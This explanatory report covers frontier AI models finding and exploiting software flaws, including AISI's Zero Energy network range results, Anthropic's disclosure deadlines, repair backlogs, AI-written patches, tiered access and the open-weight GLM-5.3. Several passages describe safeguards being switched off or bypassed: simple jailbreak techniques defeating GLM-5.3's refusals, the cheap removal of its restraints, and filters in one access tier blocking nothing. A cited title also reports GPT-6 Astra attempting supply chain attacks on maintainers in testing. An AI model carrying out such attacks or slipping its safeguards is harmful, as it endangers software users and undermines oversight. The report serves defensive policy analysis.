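After the April announcement, the security firm AISLE objected that Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it seemed, because small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could detect several of the same flaws. If such models could do the same work, keeping Mythos Preview from the public would achieve little, because their developers can't restrict who uses them.

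Critics replied that AISLE had given the models the relevant code. This makes the task much easier, because a model asked whether one short piece of code contains a flaw doesn't have to search the rest of the program.

Anthropic's work on OpenBSD, another operating system, gives an idea of what the search costs. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw there that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The successful run cost less than $50, but Anthropic could not have known beforehand which run would succeed. It made about a thousand runs for just under $20,000 in total, and the others produced several dozen more findings. Giving a model the code that contains the flaw removes nearly all of the search cost.

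False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a small model recognises every real flaw but also flags 5% of the files that have none. It would look perfect when tested on a single flawed file. But on the 6,000 Firefox files that Opus 4.6 scanned, it would raise about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to sort through them to find the 22 vulnerabilities.

AISLE's objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because software can do much of the work of choosing which code to give a model. Anthropic's own set-up ranks files by how likely they are to contain interesting flaws, then has each copy of the model concentrate on a different file. Someone with a small model could do the same and, because of its low price, afford many more runs. For memory corruption, a standard tool can then confirm which reported flaws are real. The APNIC researcher's results with ordinary commercial models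 also support AISLE's objection.

So a cheaper model with good software around it can probably find many serious flaws, but exploiting them is harder. Even Opus 4.6, a large commercial model, failed to exploit its own Firefox findings in nearly every attempt. Mythos Preview had the same trouble with harder targets. It could not produce a working exploit for the remote Linux flaws it found, or for a flaw in a program that keeps customers' virtual machines apart on shared computers.

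Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, divide exploitation further into two steps. A model first has to turn a flaw into a *primitive*, a dependable basic ability such as reading a chosen piece of memory, and then combine several primitives into a complete attack. They write that Mythos Preview's ability to do both worried Anthropic most in its internal testing, more than its ability to find complex flaws.

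A model that only detects flaws is useful to a defender, who can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. An attacker also needs a working exploit. AISLE's result is therefore good evidence that many people can now search for flaws with AI, but weak evidence that they could build something like the Chrome exploit.

That could change as open-weight models improve. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on hacking tasks, and it found a smaller gap in later tests. AISI warns that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

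### OpenAI's models on a simulated company network

AISI also tests whether models can break into a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practice attacks. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish and that AISI judged its ability similar to Mythos Preview's.

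AISI then spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It announced the first results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models broke into the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs and their cost.

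| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of such a streak. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer.

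AISI deliberately left a weak route for the models to discover in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows computers, for the company's offices, administrators and researchers. The protections included encrypted or signed internal traffic, software that monitors each computer for attacks, and a special workstation for the most sensitive administrative work.

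The models began on a machine connected to the network, with no account on the company's systems. AISI told them only to obtain the *password hash* of the research group's main administrator. This is a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can often use in place of the password itself. The models tested their own hypotheses about how the services worked, and built or repaired tools when the existing ones failed. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

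Several conditions made the attack easier than it should have been. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network. They could therefore skip the stage of the intended attack that required breaking into outward-facing machines before reaching the protected ones.

AISI had also turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal login details from a computer's memory, because it did not work well in the simulation. Attackers often use stolen login details to move through a network, so this may have made the attack considerably easier. The test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November, but the systems lacked security updates from September onwards.

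The lack of defenders probably matters most, since nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. In a well-run company, a security team might notice many hours of experiments on protected machines and disconnect the attacker's machine. Many companies have no such team and would have less chance of stopping the attack.

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them, which may be more than an ordinary customer can get. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, but it notes that a person steering the model, a larger budget or better software around it could all improve the results.

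### Why a network and a browser test different skills

Attacking a company network takes different skills from finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. The attacker looks for stored passwords, accounts with more rights than they need, and computers set up to trust each other too readily. He can often use the network's own features to get from one machine to the next, so he may never have to corrupt a program's memory.

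A browser exploit requires much deeper knowledge of a single program than an attack across many machines does. The research model had to work out how Chrome arranges its memory and chain four flaws so that each left the program in the right state for the next. It did not have to choose which of many machines to attack or keep track of information about each one.

Exploits are also easier to rehearse than network attacks. Anyone can install Chrome and test an exploit on their own copy until it works, though the finished exploit then has to work on a stranger's computer, usually without another chance to adjust it. A network attacker normally can't practice on a copy of the company's systems. The attacker can change plans during the attack, but each failed attempt may alert someone, a risk that Zero Energy left out.

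The two kinds of work overlap. According to Zorz, the models broke into Zero Energy using knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography, much of which would also help someone write exploits. But being good at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. Mythos Preview had built a browser exploit from four flaws, yet it failed to finish AISI's easier network in 7 of 10 attempts.

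OpenAI's safety rules say a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can either build exploits for new flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy mainly tests the second ability. AISI said its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach the Critical level.

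*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, scores the abilities separately. In one set of tests, models looked for new flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of attempts at the easy challenges, 30% at the medium ones and 39% at the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty. Neither model solved any of the most difficult, "Elite" challenges. In another set of tests, which required models to plan and carry out complete attacks and recover from mistakes, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

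OpenAI's models can find exploitable software flaws as well as break into networks. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra found new ones in browsers and operating systems by itself. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit writing, so the test can no longer measure how much better a newer model is. Google's release notes credit OpenAI's coding agent with finding several serious Chrome flaws.

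The closest match to Anthropic's October Chrome result came from XBOW, which used a public OpenAI model to build a full Chrome exploit chain in August, before Anthropic announced its own. The two achievements may not be equal, because XBOW's expert staff contributed to that work, while Anthropic says its research model needed little help.

It is unclear whether Anthropic or OpenAI has the stronger model for this work, because nobody has published a test of the research model on Zero Energy or of GPT-6.2 Astra on the five October targets. AISI expects to test models from other companies, which would allow a fair comparison on networks. For browsers, someone would have to give both models the same version of Chrome, budget and initial prompt, then count how often each opened Calculator.

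## Whether repairs can keep pace with discovery

AI models are finding flaws in open-source software much faster than its maintainers are repairing them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 such flaws and knew of repairs for 629. It has kept most of the others secret, which protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaws.

### Anthropic's deadlines

Researchers who report a flaw privately usually set a date on which they will publish it, because otherwise a company could ignore the flaw for years without its customers finding out. If they publish too soon, attackers learn about the flaw before a repair exists.

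When Anthropic announced the five exploits, its policy gave software makers 90 days to repair a flaw. Once a patch was available, Anthropic would generally wait another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users had time to install the patch. On 16 November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced shorter periods for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027.

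| Rule | Old policy | From January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to repair a high or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days |
| Time to repair any other flaw | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Wait for a reply before involving an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Time to repair a flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

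Anthropic's policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, allows a maker 14 days past the deadline if it is making progress on a repair. Anthropic will also negotiate a longer period for flaws that are slow to repair, such as those in critical infrastructure or in a technical standard that many programs follow.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that flaws are now harder to keep secret for 90 days. The old period was based on the assumption that two researchers were unlikely to find the same flaw at about the same time, and Anthropic says this happens more often as models improve. It gives no figures, but this happened to XBOW in August, when Google already knew about one of the flaws in XBOW's Chrome exploit chain.

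Anthropic has not always kept to its own 90-day deadline for disclosing flaws. In June, the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that ten findings had passed the deadline undisclosed, and that another 168 would do so within a month. In November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws were still overdue and gave their maintainers 30 more days. The extension was probably better for users than publishing unrepaired flaws at once, but a deadline that often passes without consequences puts little pressure on anyone to meet it.

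VulnCheck also called the old policy contradictory. It included a promise to share details "after 90 days, or after a patch is released, whichever comes first" and another to wait 45 days after the patch. The two are compatible if the first refers to a short warning and the second to a full explanation. The policy doesn't specify how much a short warning may contain, so the October post is hard to judge.

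### Seven and twelve days instead of 45

Anthropic described its Chrome exploit seven days after Google released Chrome 156, and its Linux exploit 12 days after the flaw became public. If it had waited 45 days from each of those dates, it would have described the Linux exploit on 29 November and the Chrome exploit on 4 December. The Safari and Windows fixes were already 120 and 196 days old when Anthropic published its post, so a 45-day wait would not have delayed those descriptions. Nobody outside the companies can calculate the interval for Android, because the date of Google's fix is not public.

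Whether Anthropic broke its own rule depends on what counts as "full technical details". Anthropic says the post shares "details of five attack chains". It kept the finished Linux exploit private but revealed multipath TCP's role in the attack.

The policy lets Anthropic publish sooner if the details are already public or would help defenders stop attacks in progress. The kernel's developers had explained the Linux flaw publicly, so the first exception covers part of that case. Neither exception clearly fits Chrome. The policy also allows a longer wait when a patch is unusually hard to distribute or affects unusually many machines. The Linux flaw met both conditions, so by Anthropic's own criteria there was a good argument for waiting more than 45 days.

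The argument for publishing early is that defenders learn what to patch. This worked for Linux, where Red Hat released fixed kernels within days of the post and other administrators learned of a stopgap.

Chrome users gained much less. Chrome installs all its fixes in one update, so a user only has to restart the browser and doesn't need to know which fix matters most. Anthropic could have held back its write-up on Chrome until December with little harm to those users.

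Anthropic could have privately warned the Linux distributors that the flaw gave attackers root access, and published its account once they had released their fixes. Red Hat still showed its low score on 29 October, so it had probably received no such warning. With a private warning, however, administrators would not have heard about multipath TCP until Anthropic published its account, and a warning sent to many distributors can leak.

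### How quickly attackers can use a patch

Waiting 45 days helps only if attackers can't get the same information from the patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could extract that information from patches.

Researchers first gave the models 18 repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine, as Mozilla had published them. Mythos Preview worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws, the first in about 12 minutes. It then built exploits for eight of them in roughly 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Firefox users had typically waited 19 days after a repair was published for the release that contained it. The test used the engine alone, so a real attacker would still have had to escape the browser's sandbox.

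The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, for which the models had only the compiled program from before and after each repair. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of them within six hours. It turned eight into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, built two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

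Companies can't install patches as fast as Mythos Preview can write exploits. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight Windows exploits before any of those computers received the update.

These results weaken the case for holding back write-ups but don't remove it. An attacker with a strong model can often start from the patch, but Mythos Preview failed to build full exploits for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and in April it could not exploit any of the remote Linux flaws it had found. An attacker with a similar model might have studied the Linux fix in October and still failed to get root. A write-up helps attackers most with flaws like this one, which are hard to exploit and still present on many machines.

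Defenders also have to decide which patches to install first. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends starting with flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack, then using a public forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each of the others within 30 days. This approach is sensible for an administrator with hundreds of patches waiting, but it would have put the Windows server flaw near the bottom, because the forecast gave it only about a 1% chance of being exploited.

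Microsoft's ratings are also a poor guide to what a model can do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 kernel flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and gained full control with one rated unlikely. Installing every update quickly is safer than choosing among them, if an organisation can manage it. Mozilla has made this easier for Firefox users by moving its smaller updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

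### Was it 217 repairs or 629?

All of this concerns flaws that have already been repaired, but most of the flaws Anthropic has found through Project Glasswing have not been. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in a little over a month. It added that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, report and patch them.

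In November, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity counted only 217 repairs after seven months of the project. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, explains how he got there. Garrity used Anthropic's public ledger, which has an entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. He began with 7,349 entries and removed 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. That left 5,276 flaws:

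- 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported
- 4,866 that it had reported but the ledger did not show as fixed
- 217 that the ledger showed as fixed.

Anthropic (2026) gives a much higher figure on its project dashboard, where it lists 629 flaws as repaired by maintainers. But the two sources agree almost exactly on how many flaws Anthropic had reported. Garrity's last two groups add up to 5,083, and Anthropic's total is 5,087.

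The most likely explanation is that Anthropic knows about repairs that the ledger does not yet show. Its total includes repairs by maintainers who never replied to the report, and it says some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory. The ledger also omits a flaw's project and identifier until the deadline passes. So 629 is probably more accurate, although outsiders can check Garrity's figure more easily. Anthropic had not responded to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared on 11 November.

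Maintainers had repaired 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them by Garrity's count, and 12% by Anthropic's. Poireault's rate is lower, at about 0.6%, because it compares the 217 repairs with all 37,966 possible flaws that Claude models had found. That comparison is unfair to the project, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of those flaws. Many of the reports were also recent. Garrity found that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries since September, but only 15 more flaws had been marked as fixed.

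Anthropic's figures also show a growing backlog. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, recorded the totals for 22 May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

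The share of reported flaws with a known repair doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still waiting tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. It may take less time, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every repair and maintainers will decide some flaws are not worth fixing.

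Garrity also questions Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its reviewed findings were real. *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this share includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers may choose not to fix. The figure is good evidence that Claude rarely invents flaws, but it doesn't show how many of the findings are new or important.

### A scanner for projects that want every report

Anthropic sends some of its findings to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is and writes the report. This protects maintainers from false alarms, but the firms can't keep up. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 flaws reported by 2 November had gone through them, and Anthropic reported the rest directly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said on 8 October that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws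 and that people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the models had found roughly 9,000 more, but people had reviewed only a few hundred more.

The service announced in that post, OSS Scanner, skips the review for projects that agree to do without it. A maintainer applies by proposing to add their project to a public list. Anthropic then periodically scans the code for free with its strongest models and sends the results straight to the maintainer. The shorter deadlines for 2027 don't apply to these findings, because no person has checked them.

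Anthropic accepts established projects into its scanning service if many people depend on them or they handle data from strangers, and it usually turns down new ones. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That condition is reasonable, but it excludes the projects with the fewest maintainers, whose code may need the most attention.

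The scanner gets findings to maintainers sooner by leaving them the work that the security firms used to do. The amount of work varies a lot. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs rely on. According to Poireault, he had received 45 reports from Anthropic by early November and had analysed 34. He concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity.

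Duplicate findings add to maintainers' work. Poireault reports that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed findings to maintainers who asked for them in bulk. The November dashboard shows only 3,225 findings sent without outside review, because Anthropic had discovered that many were duplicates of its other findings and stopped counting them. Maintainers had presumably already spent time on some of the duplicates.

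### 372 reports for one maintainer

The scanner worked much better for radare2, a free program for reverse engineering. One person, known as pancake, maintains its more than one million lines of code as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes what happened after he signed up.

He did so by asking OpenAI's Codex to fill in the form. Two weeks later, he received an email with 372 reports. Each explained a flaw, gave a way to reproduce it and proposed a patch. He tested the reports and spotted no false positives.

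An ordinary check would not have caught these flaws. He had used automatic testing tools on the code for years, and earlier in 2026 he had fixed everything that OpenAI's Daybreak programme found in it. He gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which builds the program with a memory-checking tool, runs it and confirms each finding.

The project's rules require a public fix for any known vulnerability within 24 hours. Meeting that deadline for 372 flaws would have meant fixing one about every four minutes. Instead, pancake asked his employer, the security company NowSecure, for a couple of weeks to work on them. He fixed about 200 in four days with the help of several AI models, including Claude Opus 5.5.

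The list then grew because, after each repair, he asked the models to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code, and one of Anthropic's reports could lead to another four bugs. He checked each new finding by hand and ended up with roughly 1,500, including duplicates and problems that would require redesigning parts of the program. At 50 repairs a day, these would take about 30 full working days, though the redesigns would probably go more slowly than the first 200 repairs.

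Besides fixing the code, he had to assess the harm each flaw could do, find out which change had introduced it and write a public advisory so that users would know to update. He eventually wrote a separate program to manage the advisories.

His account shows that one skilled person with AI tools can repair flaws very quickly. But he had years of experience with the code and an employer willing to pay for the time. A maintainer with a family and an unrelated job might have managed a few repairs each weekend, and at that rate 372 flaws would have taken a year or more.

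Larger organisations have more people for this work. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found, which pancake describes as roughly two months' work for more than 100 developers. This is more than Garrity's total for all projects, so the ledger evidently leaves out most of Mozilla's repairs. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though many of these may have been far smaller than a browser flaw.

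### Can AI also write the repairs?

If models could write reliable patches, the backlog would be much less worrying. The patches included with the radare2 reports were a useful start but often needed more work. Some fixed a symptom but not its cause, some didn't account for relevant design decisions, and some left similar bugs in nearby code.

Researchers at the password-manager company 1Password found much the same in a large experiment (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in Chrome, the Linux kernel, the mail server Exim, Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, and two tools that programmers use to build other software, Apache ActiveMQ and Spring AI.

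The researchers chose six hard cases, in which the official repair had changed several parts of the program. All six flaws had become public between late March and mid-May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training. The models could read the full source code but were not allowed to look up the official repair, and the researchers excluded from the main results any attempt in which a model did so.

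In some runs the model had one attempt at a patch, in others it could revise its patch after an automatic check, and in others it could explore freely. The researchers also varied the instructions, and some of the information they gave the models was incomplete or wrong, as is often the case in bug reports. Both models then graded every patch. To count as clean, a patch had to close all the known ways of exploiting the flaw without wrongly changing how the program worked.

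1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) found that, on average, only 26% of the LLMs' patches fixed the flaw without adding a new one or changing the program's behaviour. About 54% left the flaw open, added a new one or did both. The remaining 20% fixed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour. 1Password also classed more than a third of the patches that fixed a flaw as fragile, meaning a later change to the code could easily undo them. Without the fragile ones, the share of good patches falls to about 17%, one of the researchers told eSecurityPlanet (*1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*).

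The most common failures are easy to miss. Suppose a program mishandles long file names in five places, and the test for the flaw tries only one of them. A model may add a check only there. The patch passes the test and the maintainer closes the report, but an attacker can still exploit the other four. This may be worse than no patch, because the maintainer now believes the problem is solved.

Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to break something or hide a flaw than to fix one. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) rejects their figures, pointing out that the study's grading system missed most of the defects it was built to catch. This seriously undermines the exact percentages. But a grader that misses defects makes patches look better than they are, so the true share of clean patches may well be lower than the reported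 26%. It would be higher only if the graders had also rejected many good patches.

The choice of flaws is a better reason for caution, because the results varied widely between the six flaws and most flaws are simpler than these. Many of the radare2 repairs were probably small changes, which would help explain how pancake could finish 50 a day.

Generating patches is also cheap. SecurityBrief UK reports an average cost per attempt, including the automatic check, of $2.11 for GPT-5.5 and $2.81 for Opus 4.8. If one attempt in four succeeds, a clean patch costs around $10. Identifying the successful attempt is harder, and the grading problems suggest that models can't yet do it reliably. For now, someone who knows the code has to read every patch, so repairs are still limited by the time of the same few people who have to read the reports.

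Both models in the study are older than the research model, and no one has published a test of how well the research model repairs flaws. Newer models may do considerably better. But the patches that disappointed pancake had similar faults, and they came from a service that uses Anthropic's strongest models, several months after 1Password began its experiment. Repeating the experiment with newer models would require new flaws, because the official repairs for the six in the study are now public and may be in the models' training data.

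## Who should be able to use such models

Customers cannot use the research model. Two days after Anthropic announced the exploits, InternetUA reported that the company had not given the model's name or a release date. Anthropic has since offered a new model, Mythos 5.2, to vetted security professionals. Mythos 5.2 might be a version of the research model, but the only evidence is the timing, and Anthropic routinely tests research prototypes as well as the models it sells.

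The models Anthropic already sells are strong enough that it has to decide who may use them for hacking. It changed its rules on 6 October, three weeks before it announced the five exploits.

### Three tiers of access

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls hacking ability "dual use" because the skill that lets a security team find and fix a flaw also lets a criminal exploit it. The Claude models that anyone can buy therefore have filters that block most security work, including some harmless programming.

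Anthropic used to make exceptions through two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams Opus and Sonnet with weaker filters. Anthropic has merged them into one programme with three tiers. The tiers include the same models, but the filters block less in each higher tier. The table is based on the early December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants.

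| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations whose testers specialise in attacks | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids |
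| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Writing exploits, as the research model did, requires at least Red Team Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, so a skilled researcher who works alone may use Mythos to confirm a flaw but not to build an exploit chain. Every tier bans denial-of-service attacks, so no customer may use Claude to keep a server offline, as the Windows exploit could.

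An individual who wants Defense Access must show photo ID and describe their work. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recent CVE credit or a recognised accreditation. It must also declare that it checks its employees' backgrounds and controls what its machines can send to the internet. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic normally stores data from customers in all tiers to look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

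The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains why the company might turn an applicant down. Anthropic considers whether someone could force the applicant to share its access, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. Companies that sell phone-unlocking tools to the police are obvious customers for something like the Android exploit, but they would probably struggle to be accepted.

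Anthropic used CyScenarioBench, a test of multi-stage attacks, to measure how much each tier lets through. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the filters on the publicly available model stopped every attempt at the first prompt. The filters stopped 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no filters.

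Anthropic still blocks a few actions for Red Team customers, such as deploying ransomware. But for attacks like those in the test, it has to rely on choosing trustworthy organisations and noticing misuse quickly. Each organisation can have up to 75 users, any of whom might be careless or dishonest.

### Why defenders might go first

If defenders get a powerful model a few months before attackers have one as good, they can fix many flaws before attackers find them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, give this as Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April.

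Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* added a second reason in June. The company would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow useful work before releasing such a model to everyone. It had not developed them, and it knew of no other company that had.

Alex Stamos, who used to run security at Facebook and Yahoo, supported the restriction. He told Platformer in April that Glasswing was "really necessary" (*Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*), but expected open-weight models to catch up at finding bugs within about six months.

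Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Todd notes that only some partners were surveyed for this number, and that fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. The partners' head start helped only with the flaws they fixed, and repairs have fallen far behind, at least in open-source software.

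The argument for going first also assumes that attackers lack similar tools. That assumption was already doubtful for finding flaws. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could find many of the same bugs without Mythos, and that AISLE claimed its own agents did better in several tests. The assumption was more plausible for building exploits until the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

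### GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would delay the public release for two weeks of safety work, during which only selected security partners could use it. Z.ai then published the model under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

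Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But *GLM-5.3*, the company's description of the model, calls its hacking ability "emergent" and says it "developed faster than we expected". Both accounts can be true if the training worked better than planned. The model uses the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all its gains come from further training. Other developers with a good base model may therefore be able to make similar progress without training a new one.

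Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in September, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the main results. Given known bugs in V8, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

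An Anthropic researcher also let GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, spending less than an hour on it personally. The model found several unknown bugs in the JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files on the visitor's computer. This sounds very close to the research model's Chrome exploit, but the local build the researcher used probably lacked the browser's outer sandbox, because bugs in the JavaScript engine alone should not get a page past it.

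These results make it hard to argue that attackers lack tools like the one Anthropic restricted in April, but they don't show that attackers have anything as good as the research model or GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind on hacking tasks, a smaller gap than for the open-weight models of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 similar to a Claude model released four months earlier.

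If a gap of 4 to 7 months also applied to the research model, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between late February and late May 2027. This is a rough guess, because Anthropic had been using the research model for some time before October and nobody outside the company has measured it.

Restricting access for a few months can still be worthwhile, because many patches reach users within weeks. But open-source maintainers will need far more than a few months to fix the thousands of flaws already in their backlog.

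### Safeguards that users can remove

Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out those systems, leaving only the training to limit misuse.

Fasano and colleagues got around GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's restraints costs about $1,200, which is little for a criminal group and much less than the price of an exploit.

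Anthropic can close the account of a customer who misuses Claude, but Z.ai cannot take back a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a choice between temporary and permanent guardrails. Z.ai vetted users for two weeks, while Anthropic and OpenAI still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

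Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a reason to make a free rival look dangerous. But Fasano and colleagues report that a separate assessment by the US testing centre on 17 September ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. This supports Anthropic's view of the model's ability, though not necessarily its view of the harm.

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that by 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert took this as an argument against banning open models. He was less sure by the end of the month, when he returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) after a rush of critical flaws that some people called "Black October".

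Neither observation is strong evidence. An attacker who runs a model on his own computers leaves no record with its developer, so investigators may never learn which model he used. Stamos had warned in April that criminals would be able to work without leaving such traces. On the other hand, a rush of newly disclosed flaws doesn't show that attacks have increased, because defenders using AI would produce one too.

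Figures on exploitation have a similar weakness. Todd reports that VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same share as for flaws in general. Aviv Nahum, who runs a security firm, told him that attackers choose flaws by how easily they can reach them and what they can gain. This is a good reason not to treat every AI discovery as an emergency. But the count only includes flaws that somebody identified as AI discoveries, usually because a defender reported them, so it would miss most of those that attackers found with a model and kept secret.

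### Small teams, and the company that chooses

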